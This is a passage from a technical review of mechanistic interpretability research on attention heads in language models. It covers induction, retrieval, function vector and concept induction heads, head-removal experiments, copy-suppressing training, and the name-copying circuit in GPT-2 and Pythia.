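The small counts also differ from the 22 heads that Venkatesh needed in Pythia-1.4B, but one study measured accuracy and the other measured loss. Suppose a model gives [B] a probability of 10% and the next most likely token 5%. If removing heads lowers the logit of [B] by 1, the model's top choice becomes wrong, while its loss rises by slightly less than 1 nat. Accuracy can therefore fall to zero long before the loss has risen by 4.7 nats. A few heads may be enough to determine which token ranks first,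 while many others add smaller amounts to its probability.

Before any heads were removed, accuracy in Xu's tests was also only 1% to 5% in every model above 124 million parameters. When Xu removed 11 random heads from the relevant layers of Pythia 1B, accuracy rose from 4% to 36%. Eight further random choices gave an average of 8%, with results from 0.65% to 28%. Xu found no consistent explanation. Some heads in this model apparently suppress copying, so the intact model's accuracy understates what its copying heads can do. In OLMoE, random removals caused nearly three quarters as much damage as removing the circuit, which makes the count of four heads in that circuit less convincing. However, removing those four heads hurt the prediction of repeated tokens in ordinary web text 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did.

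Xu also reports that a steady 17–19% of heads do some identifiable job, such as copying or attending to the previous token, in models of 124, 160 and 410 million parameters. This figure is partly a product of the method, because Xu classified only the top 30 of 144 heads or the top 80 of 384. Both are about 21% of the total, so the result could not have been higher than that at any size.

### Retrieval heads

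In larger models, researchers have mainly counted retrieval heads, which Wu and colleagues found by asking models about a sentence hidden in a long text. A head counts as copying a token if the position it attends to most lies in the hidden sentence and holds the very token that the model is writing. The score is

retrieval score = tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copies / all tokens of the hidden sentence

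If the sentence has ten tokens and the head copies nine of them, the score is 0.9. The team averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with three sentences, 20 text lengths and ten positions. A head with an average above 0.1 counted as a retrieval head.

The models came from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5) and six sizes, five between 6 and 34 billion parameters and one, the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7B, with about 47 billion in total. According to the paper's summary, retrieval heads make up under 5% of all heads in every model, but the detailed results give a range of about 3% to 6%. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied. If the share stayed constant at 5%, a model with 1,000 heads would have about 50 retrieval heads, and one with 4,000 would have about 200. In Pythia, by contrast, the share of heads needed for copying random tokens fell as the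 models grew.

The evidence for a constant share is weaker than the number of models suggests, because some of them are not independent cases. Chat models and long-context versions largely keep the retrieval heads of the model they started from, with correlations above 0.8 between their scores. The threshold of 0.1 is also low enough to hide large differences between models. Llama-2-7B has 12 heads that copied at least part of the sentence in every test, while Yi-6B has 36. Yi-6B uses grouped-query attention and Llama-2-7B does not, so if sharing always concentrated copying in fewer heads, we would expect Yi-6B to have fewer. The problem with Venkatesh's removals does not affect this comparison, because each query head was scored separately.

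Retrieval heads contribute to the answers. When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model they tested scored below 50 on finding the hidden sentence, while switching off random heads had much less effect. When they switched off only the strongest heads, a model often recovered part of the sentence, such as the sandwich but not the park in which to eat it. The remaining heads copied different pieces of the text, so they divide the work to some extent.

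A constant share could also reflect how developers enlarge their models. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) point out in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* that most open model families add heads as they grow and keep the width of each head fixed. They compared models with 0.6 billion parameters that had either many narrow heads or fewer wide ones, with the same number of attention parameters and the same ratio of query heads to key-value heads. The table gives averages over three training runs and counts only heads that can attend to the whole text. The last column is an average score out of 100 on RULER, a set of long-context tests.

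| Head width | Heads | Retrieval heads | Share | RULER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 7.0 | 7% | 31.3 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 17% | 35.5 |
| 512 | 24 | 6.3 | 26% | 41.2 |

When a model of fixed size has fewer, wider attention heads, the number of retrieval heads hardly changes, but their share of all heads and the attention capacity they take up both more than triple. Retrieval also improves, although scores vary a lot between runs. At 3 billion parameters, the widest heads again did best, scoring 50.9 against 35.9 for the narrowest. Widening only the queries and keys helped much more than widening only the values, which suggests that narrow heads have trouble finding the right place in a long text. The share of retrieval heads can therefore change greatly at a fixed model size, and models with the same number of retrieval heads can differ in how well they retrieve.

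### Better copying with fewer induction heads

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, provide the clearest case of a count that doesn't track ability. They trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and gave some of them an extra component at the output that can point directly at earlier tokens. The final probability of a token v is

p(v) = (1 − λ) × p_LM(v) + λ × p_copy(v)

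where p_LM is the ordinary prediction, p_copy is the total weight that the extra component puts on earlier occurrences of v, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the model relies on copying at that point. Suppose the component puts a weight of 0.8 on earlier occurrences of [urs], λ is 0.9, and the ordinary prediction gives [urs] only 0.01. The final probability is then 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.72.

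The team tested the ordinary and copy-paste models on random sequences repeated once, and counted every ordinary attention head with a prefix matching score above 0.3 as an induction head. With 64 tokens in each copy, the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter models had 13 to 15 induction heads and the copy-paste models had 4. The copy-paste models with access to the whole text still predicted the second copy almost perfectly at every length tested, while the ordinary models got worse as the sequences grew. At 1,024 tokens per copy, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 nats, worse than the 10.8 nats of a uniform guess, even though both copies fit within its training length.

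The four heads don't outperform the fifteen on their own, because the extra component, which the count leaves out, does much of the copying. A count of induction heads will miss copying in any model that also copies by other means. As in Pythia-160M, heads in the ordinary model pass the attention test, but the model's predictions are worse than guessing.

Godey and Artzi trace part of the difficulty to the output layer, which has to turn a fairly short list of numbers into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. During training, the error signal loses more than 99% of its magnitude as it passes back through this layer. The team trained models with 135 million parameters on sequences that repeat a single symbol, one of the easiest copying tasks. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, the ordinary model was only 34% accurate, while the copy-paste model solved the task at every vocabulary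 size. When the team blocked the training signal that flows from the extra component into the rest of a language model, most of the benefit disappeared.

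## What models lose when copying heads are removed or never formed

Induction heads may help with more than repetition. Olsson and colleagues argued that they account for most in-context learning, and in OPT-66B, the heads that matter least for ordinary tasks do little prefix matching. In large models, though, both pieces of evidence are correlational. A stronger test is to remove the heads from a trained model, or train a model in a way that discourages them from forming, and see which abilities it lacks.

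Removing a few heads doesn't always stop a model from copying. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads from each of several models reduced their gain from repetition by between 3.6% and 63.7%. The losses in GPT-2 medium (4.7%) and GPT-2 large (3.6%) were among the smallest. The study suggests that other heads compensate. But five heads are 1.3% of the total in GPT-2 medium and 0.7% in GPT-2 large, so the test also removed a smaller share of their heads than it would in a small model.

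In Pythia 2.8B, the same study removed 443 of the 1,024 heads, a group in which induction heads are concentrated. This eliminated 97.1% of the gain from repetition, while removing 443 of the other heads eliminated 2.9%. When the control heads were drawn from the same layers as the group, about half of them were also in the group, and removing them eliminated 90.5%. Because of this overlap, the test doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the group itself and how much from its layers.

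### Removing heads from models of 8 and 20 billion parameters

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova tested whether Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B need induction heads to learn from examples. They ranked heads by prefix matching score and removed the top 1%, then the top 3%. These were about 10 and 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads, and about 23 and 69 of InternLM's 2,304. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output on unrelated English text. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

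The first tasks were artificial, so the models had to rely on the prompt. In one, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they alternated, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. In another, a fruit paired with an animal, such as "grape shark", was Foo, and furniture paired with a profession, such as "couch soldier", was Bar. The table gives accuracy in percent with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would give 50%.

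| Model | Task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Alternating letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | Alternating letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B | Word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

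The 31.6-point drop in the first row is the largest that removing 1% of heads caused in any task. It removed about three quarters of Llama's advantage over guessing, while InternLM lost just under two fifths of its own. InternLM lost more on a harder version with four labels and 20 examples, where removing the top 3% of heads cut accuracy from 77.3% to 41.3% and removing random heads cut it only to 73.1%.

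Strict copying can't solve these tasks, although the answer always appears in the prompt. The prompt ends with a colon, and the labels after the earlier colons are about half Foo and half Bar. To help, a head has to favour the labels of the examples that resemble the new one. The team also left out examples that shared a word with the query, such as "mango monkey" when the query was "mango shark". If induction heads help with these tasks, they are matching categories as well as tokens.

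Crosbie and Shutova then measured how much ten examples improve accuracy over none on standard classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is subjective. Removing the 1% of Llama's heads with the highest prefix matching scores reduced this benefit by 63.8% on the subjectivity task, while removing random heads reduced it by 11.8%. On a sentiment task, the benefit fell by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. But on a hate speech task, removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones. In InternLM, too, removing induction heads generally did more harm than removing random ones.

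In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui found that an even smaller removal did more damage on similar tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing one head made little difference, but removing three or more lowered the share of letter patterns that the model labelled correctly by about 75 percentage points. However, they counted whatever token the model wrote next as its answer, whereas Crosbie and Shutova compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels. Doan and colleagues found that the damaged model often produced broken output, so some of the drop probably reflects a failure to answer properly rather than just a lost ability to recognise patterns. Llama-2-13B behaved similarly, while Qwen2.5-7B declined more gradually.

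### Blocking what the heads read

Removing a head also removes any functions it has besides induction, so Crosbie and Shutova also tried leaving the heads in place and blocking only part of their attention. They set selected attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. This stopped each token from attending to tokens that came directly after earlier tokens of its own category. If the prompt contained "mango monkey", for example, the token for "grape" in a later example could not attend to "monkey". The final colon could not attend to the labels, because labels follow colons. In the letter tasks, they applied the block only to labels, colons and line breaks.

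Blocking the heads did roughly as much damage as removing them. On the alternating letters, blocking the top 1% left Llama at 65.3% and InternLM at 72.1%, compared with 59.7% and 73.4% after removal. Blocking the top 3% left InternLM at 61.2%, well below the 72.5% it scored with those heads removed.

Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads work mainly through the induction pattern. The result shows that the heads' effect depends on where they attend. But a head that can't attend to the labels can't help choose between them, whatever method it uses, so the block would also disable heads that don't rely on induction. The team also did not apply the same block to random heads. The extra damage in InternLM may occur because attention weights sum to 1, so a blocked head has to attend to something else and may write misleading information, while a removed head contributes only its average.

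### Function vector heads

Induction heads could also matter in these experiments because some of them do more than copy. Yin and Steinhardt tried to separate copying from another mechanism in 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models, and Llama 2 7B.

In the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer, "Cairo", does not appear, so no head can copy it. The model has to work out that the task is to name a capital and then recall Egypt's. Function vector heads carry information about the task. The sum of their average outputs is a "function vector", and in most of the 12 models, adding this vector to a run with useless examples restored most of the accuracy that good examples give.

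To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt used a method that Todd and colleagues had introduced in 2024. They first record a head's average output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffle the answers, as in "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:", so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. Finally, they insert the head's average output into a run on the shuffled prompt:

function vector score = P(right answer, with the average inserted) − P(right answer, without it)

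If inserting the output raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.05 to 0.20, the score is 0.15. The team averaged this score over many tasks and identified induction heads by their prefix matching scores on 50 random tokens repeated once.

Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the models, no head ranks in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap is 5% to 15%. But the scores are related. A typical function vector head has a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of the heads in its model, and a typical induction head ranks similarly high on function vector score. Removing heads with high induction scores therefore also removes some that carry information about the task.

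To remove one type of head while sparing the other, Yin and Steinhardt skipped heads in the top 2% by function vector score when removing induction heads, and those in the top 2% by induction score when removing function vector heads. They removed between 1% and 20% of all heads and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each.

Without this precaution, removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. With the precaution, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered it substantially. The team concludes that earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from heads that are both induction heads and function vector heads.

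The comparison favours function vector heads in one respect. The team chose them for their measured effect on answers in prompts with examples, but chose induction heads only for where they attend on random tokens. The tasks used to choose function vector heads were different from the test tasks but of the same general kind, so it is less surprising that these heads matter for the test tasks.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Crosbie and Shutova used classification tasks whose labels appear in the prompt, so a large part of each task is attending to the right earlier label. A capital city or a translation has to come from what the model learned in training. Neither team ran the other's test, so we don't know how much of the damage to the Foo and Bar tasks would remain if the function vector heads were left intact.

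The result is nearly the opposite when in-context learning is measured as Olsson and colleagues do, by the fall in loss over a text. In models larger than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this measure more than removing function vector heads did. Evidence about one meaning of "in-context learning" therefore doesn't transfer to the other.

### Whether the role of induction heads shrinks with size

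Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads and removing function vector heads had similar effects on learning from examples in Pythia 70M. As model size grew, removing function vector heads became increasingly more harmful to this learning than removing induction heads. Induction heads matter more for the fall in loss, but the difference was smaller in larger models.

The first trend could partly come from how accurate the models are before any heads are removed. A small model that solves few of the tasks has little accuracy to lose, so removing heads can't do much damage, which also limits any gap between removals. This wouldn't explain why, above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads does no more harm than removing random ones.

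The head scores don't follow the trend, since induction scores are similar at all model sizes and function vector scores show no clear pattern. Function vector scores are highest in Pythia 1B and 1.4B and very low in Pythia 70M and Llama 2 7B. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that wide heads may carry function vectors better, since the heads in Pythia 1B and 1.4B have 256 and 128 dimensions, compared with 64 to 80 in other models of similar size. The effect of head width is hard to separate from that of parameter count in these models.

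Training can also change the balance when depth stays the same. Kapl and colleagues repeated the test on three models with the depth of a 3-billion-parameter reference model: an ordinary model, the model grown by copying layers, and a "looped" model, which runs a block of eight layers twice in each pass. In all three, removing function vector heads hurt learning from examples more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the fall in loss more. However, removing larger shares of induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one on both measures.

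Kapl and colleagues also removed 9% of heads and measured the damage at each position in a text. After the first few tokens, the damage from removing function vector heads largely levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. This makes sense for copying, because a longer text contains more to copy. Induction heads eventually mattered more than function vector heads for predicting later tokens in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary model within the 4,096 tokens of context.

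InternLM2-20B is the largest model in any of these removal experiments, and nobody has published the test that spares function vector heads on a model that large. Yin and Steinhardt's trend ends at about 7 billion parameters. Extending it to 70 billion would be a guess, particularly because the two largest models they tested come from different families and have very different function vector scores.

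### Induction heads that become function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads as the Pythia models trained. Many heads that ended up with high function vector scores first had induction scores as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose. The team never saw a head change in the other direction.

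One explanation is that function vector heads develop from induction heads. An induction head already compares the current position with earlier ones and retrieves information from what followed them. A head that reads across several examples could start with this ability and then learn to retrieve something more abstract, such as the relation between a country and its capital. Training would favour this once it worked better than copying. However, some function vector heads have low induction scores throughout training, which is hard to explain this way.

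The other explanation is that these heads act as both induction heads and function vector heads. Their induction scores would then fall because they spread their attention over more kinds of text, even though they still copy. But removing function vector heads with low induction scores still does considerable harm, and these heads should matter less if function vector heads depended on induction. Yin and Steinhardt lean towards the stepping-stone account but call it a conjecture. They propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.

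### Two ways to copy a word

Copying may involve more than one type of head. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token induction heads, which copy text piece by piece, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word or name. They studied Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

One tokenizer splits the bird name "waxwing" into [w][ax][wing]. When a model is repeating "the waxwing" from earlier in a text and [w] appears again, a token induction head can copy [ax] and then [wing], one token at a time, without representing the bird.

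A concept induction head can act before the word begins. At the second "the", it attends to [wing], the last piece of the earlier word, where the model has already combined the pieces into a representation of the bird. The head copies this representation to the current position, and the model then has to turn it into the pieces [w], [ax] and [wing]. In an Italian sentence, the same representation could lead the model to produce the Italian name instead.

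The team used this difference to find the heads. They took a sequence of random tokens ending in a word of several tokens, repeated it, and recorded each head's output at the token just before the word's second appearance. They then inserted this output into a run where the first half of the text was different, so the word had not appeared before. If this raised the probability of the word's second token, the head had probably carried information about the whole word. To find token induction heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the very next token.

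Few heads rank near the top on both scores. Concept induction heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, while token induction heads are more scattered and often late in the network. However, the third-strongest token induction head in Llama-2-7B also attends to the ends of words, so some heads may copy the next unit, whatever its size.

Feucht and colleagues tested what concept induction heads and token induction heads do by giving models a list of ten words followed by a partly completed second list, which repeated the words, translated them, or gave their synonyms or antonyms. When they removed concept induction heads from Llama-2-7B, accuracy fell on translations, synonyms and antonyms, but the model could still copy random tokens. When they removed token induction heads, it could no longer copy random tokens but could still translate words and give synonyms and antonyms. It could copy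 English words after either removal, presumably because the remaining heads were enough. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, but the effect of removing token induction heads from Pythia-6.9B was less clear.

Models without their strongest token induction heads also began to paraphrase text they were asked to copy. The team asked Llama-2-7B to copy a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire* after removing 32 of its 1,024 heads. The model left out "not without pleasure", changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest, but mostly kept the meaning. Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a short Python loop, started to rewrite it in a more compact form that does the same thing. The team chose 32 because removing more heads could stop the copying altogether. These examples are selected, but they illustrate how a model can preserve a passage's meaning without being able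 to reproduce its exact words.

Concept induction heads mainly carry the meaning of a word, while function vector heads carry the operation to perform on it, although the same head scores highest for both in the two Llama models. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept induction heads from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translates another word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7B then tended to write the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function vector heads instead changed the output language but not the word being translated.

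All four models have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether larger models rely more on the concept route. The searches of the larger OPT-66B and Llama-2-70B used random tokens, which have no meaning to copy, so they could have missed many concept induction heads. Large models may rely heavily on these heads when repeating familiar names.

### Training without a reward for copying

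Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) trained a model without rewarding it for copying, to test whether a model needs strong induction heads while it is learning. They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

The model is trained on ordinary text, but a token doesn't count towards the loss if it and the token before it have already appeared together, in that order, in the context. When [D][urs][ley] appears a second time, [urs] and [ley] don't count, but [D] does unless the token before it is also the same as the first time. This rule removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

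The main HAPAX model and the ordinary model each have 1 billion parameters and 128 heads. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower. Twelve heads in the ordinary model reached a prefix matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. To check that this wasn't just the result of learning from fewer tokens, the researchers trained a third model for 5,000 steps with the same number of tokens left out at random. It copied 93.5% of the random tokens correctly, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model at that point.

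The team then tested learning from five examples, and in some prompts made sure that none of the examples contained the right answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of five words | 95.6 | 17.1 |
| Singular to plural | 63.9 | 76.6 |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 64.6 | 17.4 |
| Sentiment, right answer absent from the examples | 2.7 | 36.8 |
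| Average of 34 tasks that don't require copying | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| The same average, right answer absent from the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 |

As expected, the HAPAX model did badly on tasks that require copying the answer from the input. On the other 34 tasks, it was nearly as accurate as the ordinary model on average, and it began to learn them at about the same point in training.

The sentiment results show that copying can contribute a lot even to a task that doesn't seem to require it. Because there are only a few possible labels, the right one usually appears in the examples, and the ordinary model benefits from repeating labels. When the right label is missing from the examples, repeating one is always wrong, and the ordinary model almost always fails. This fits Crosbie and Shutova's results, since their tasks also have a few labels that recur in the prompt.

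HAPAX removes the reward for copying, but it also trains the model to avoid copying. At every position that still counts toward the loss, the next token has never followed the current token earlier in the context, so the simple copying rule is always wrong there. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix matching scores in the HAPAX model lowered the probability of the right token on repeated random text, compared with two in the ordinary model. Prompts that don't contain the right answer therefore favor the HAPAX model, and its higher average on them doesn't mean that it is better at learning from examples in general.

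Plurals are a better test because two different nouns rarely have the same plural and it makes no difference whether the team excludes the right answer. The HAPAX model was more accurate on plurals and on translating single words, although both models got less than 7% of the translations right on average. Strong induction heads do not seem necessary for tasks like these.

Şahin and colleagues also found that function vector heads and concept induction heads still developed in the HAPAX model, and that function vector heads remained important for learning from examples. Their experiment is close to the one Yin and Steinhardt proposed, and the result counts against the idea that function vector heads need to develop from a large set of strong induction heads. It doesn't rule out the stepping-stone account, because the HAPAX model retained some ability to copy, and weak induction may be enough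 for a function vector head to begin developing.

A stricter version also counted similar tokens as repetitions, such as "National" with and without a space before it, and so left out 52.5% of the tokens. It did much worse on the usual prompts, averaging 10.9%, and somewhat worse than the ordinary model even when the right answers were absent, at 12.8%. This may be because fuzzy copying helps with learning from examples, or because this version discards much other useful training.

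The HAPAX model never went through the phase change, a sudden drop in loss. Its advantage at the 500th token over the 50th worsened during training, even though it was learning tasks from examples. When the team measured this advantage only on tokens that could not be copied, the ordinary model showed no sudden improvement either, and the two models did not differ significantly. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to come mostly from copying, at least in models of this size.

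The main comparison uses one training run of each kind. Two more pairs of runs on different hardware gave similar results, as did a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters.

### Training with extra copying practice

The opposite intervention is to give a model more copying to learn from. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz mixed short artificial texts into the training data, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again. At the start of training, one of these preceded about half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. Other versions reversed the second copy or included both kinds of text. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters with and without the artificial texts, using the same number of updates and therefore the same total computation.

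Stronger induction heads did not make the models better at learning from examples. In the two smaller sizes, extra copying practice on artificial texts produced induction heads in earlier layers, but accuracy on tasks with examples was about the same. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did clearly better on 19 short tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list. Models trained only on natural text also predicted ordinary text better at every size. The artificial texts replaced some natural text, which may account for part of this.

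Sabry and Belz tested whether the models used their induction heads by removing the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the 19 tasks.

| Parameters | Natural text: top heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | Extra copying: top heads removed | Extra copying: random heads removed |
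|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, removing the top induction heads hurt models trained only on natural text more than models given extra training on copying. The study concludes that training can make induction heads more visible without making the model depend on them. The extra training may teach several heads to copy, so that they can serve as backups for one another.

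The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The team describes the removed heads as the top 2% in each layer, but no layer has more than 24 heads, so it removed one per layer. In the models trained on natural text, only 3 of the 12 removed heads had a positive induction score at the smallest size, 7 of 30 at the middle size and 12 of 30 at the largest. Much of the damage could therefore have come from heads unrelated to copying. The 17% improvement after removing random heads from the smallest model also suggests that the results are very noisy.

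At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had stronger induction heads than the model given extra copying practice, and twice as many with a positive score. Its larger loss at that size would be expected if stronger heads do more, so the case that visible heads can go unused depends on the two smaller sizes.

The table also does not show induction heads becoming less important in larger models, although Yin and Steinhardt's results suggest that they would. But Sabry and Belz did not spare function vector heads, and their models cover only the lower part of Yin and Steinhardt's range. Like Şahin and colleagues, they had to train every model from scratch, which takes far more compute than removing heads from an existing one. The largest model in these two from-scratch studies has 2.8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of the size of OPT-66B.

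## Circuits that pick and copy a name or label, from GPT-2 to Chinchilla

Removing heads shows which abilities depend on them, but not how the heads work together. To find that out, researchers trace a circuit by starting from the model's answer and working backwards through the heads that contributed to it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, for a task where the model must choose which of two names to copy.

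The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". The simple copying rule would predict "the", because "the" came after "to" earlier in the sentence. GPT-2 small still preferred the right name over the other one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. The right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other's, making it about 35 times as likely.

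### Path patching

The team wanted to measure how much one head affects another through the direct connection between them. Removing the head doesn't isolate this, because the removal also changes everything else downstream. Their method, path patching, uses a second sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name repeats, so nothing in the sentence tells the model which name to choose. Testing the path from a head h to a later component r takes three steps:

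1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, but give h its output from the changed sentence and hold all other heads at their original outputs. Record what r now receives.
3. Run it on the original sentence once more, give r the recorded input, and let everything after r respond normally.

If the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks, the model was using that path. The team first tested the path from every head to the logits, then the paths leading to the heads they had identified, and kept working back towards the start of the network.

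### The circuit in GPT-2 small

The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, of seven kinds.

| Kind of head | Attends from | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | Records at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
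| Inhibition | Last word | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Last word | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | Last word | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Last word | Varies | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |

The three name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy any name they attend to, the team passed names through the heads' output-value weights. The input name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

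Name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John" because four inhibition heads change the name movers' queries. Patching the paths from these four heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect.

This position comes from the duplicate token heads and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with outputs from sentences with the wrong position information reduced the right name's lead by at least 88% as much as patching the inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

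In this circuit, later heads use the output of an induction head at the second "John" as a pointer to the first "John". Under the simple rule, that induction head would instead raise the probability of "went". The team confirmed that the circuit's induction heads match prefixes and copy on random tokens, but did not work out how their output encodes a position. A head that passes the random-token test can evidently help a model choose a name without copying anything itself.

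### What the circuit leaves out

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names. The right name kept 87% of its lead. But this is a weak test, because a smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came even closer to the full model. Its lead differed from the full model's by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit.

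But the smaller circuit leaves out heads that take over when the name movers are removed. The team had found that removing all three name movers from the full model reduced the lead by only 5%. It added the eight strongest of these replacement heads to the circuit as backup name movers. The team suspects that they exist because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so rewards spare capacity.

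A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether both get equally worse at the task. They did when the team removed random sets of heads or all heads of one kind. But when the team searched for the sets that would make the two differ most, it found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. The 26 heads therefore describe well how the model normally does the task, but not everything it could use to do it. The team also left the MLP layers unexplained, although the model can't do the task without the ones after the first layer.

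The circuit does correctly predict one way to make the model err. If the model avoids whichever name repeats, it should make more mistakes when both names repeat. The team therefore added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John hands over the milk, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned "John" instead.

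### GPT-2 medium

Wang and colleagues also briefly examined GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads. A small set of heads again affected the answer directly, but not all of them attended to the two names, so the team expected more complex behaviour. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, then traced the circuit in GPT-2 medium and found every kind of head that had been found in the smaller model's circuit.

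The circuits differ mainly in their negative heads. In GPT-2 small, these heads lower the logit of the right name. In GPT-2 medium, the one active negative head attends only to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John" instead. This head contributes more to the right name's lead than any other head.

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these heads for anything besides this type of sentence. Their second task lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model again has to pick one of several candidates and copy it. The two circuits contain 32 heads between them and share 25 (78%), whereas two unrelated sets of this size would share about two.

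The colour circuit lacks three inhibition heads and the negative head. It instead has three "content gatherer" heads, which collect information about the object in question and steer the mover heads towards the right colour rather than away from a wrong one. When the team blocked these three heads from reading the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance level for three colours.

GPT-2 medium's accuracy on the colour task is only 49.6%. Its inhibition heads are active but spread their signal over all the colours. When the team made four heads behave as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is good evidence that part of the name circuit is a general mechanism for choosing between candidates in the context. However, it comes from a single model, and the two tasks were similar enough for the team to expect some overlap.

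### Pythia, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

The widest comparison across sizes is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024). They tested Pythia models on the name task throughout their training on 300 billion tokens, and searched for circuits in the models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Path patching every snapshot would have taken too long, so they used gradients to estimate each connection's importance, then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

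To check whether the algorithm stayed the same, the team used path patching at three stages: the heads that write the answer, the heads that steer them, and the heads that detect the repeated name. At each stage, it calculated

share explained = effect of the expected kinds of head / effect of all heads feeding that stage

This share was above 70% for the heads that write the answer and generally above 50% at the other stages. It changed little after the circuit had formed. The check covers models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and leaves out Pythia-70M because that model never learns the task.

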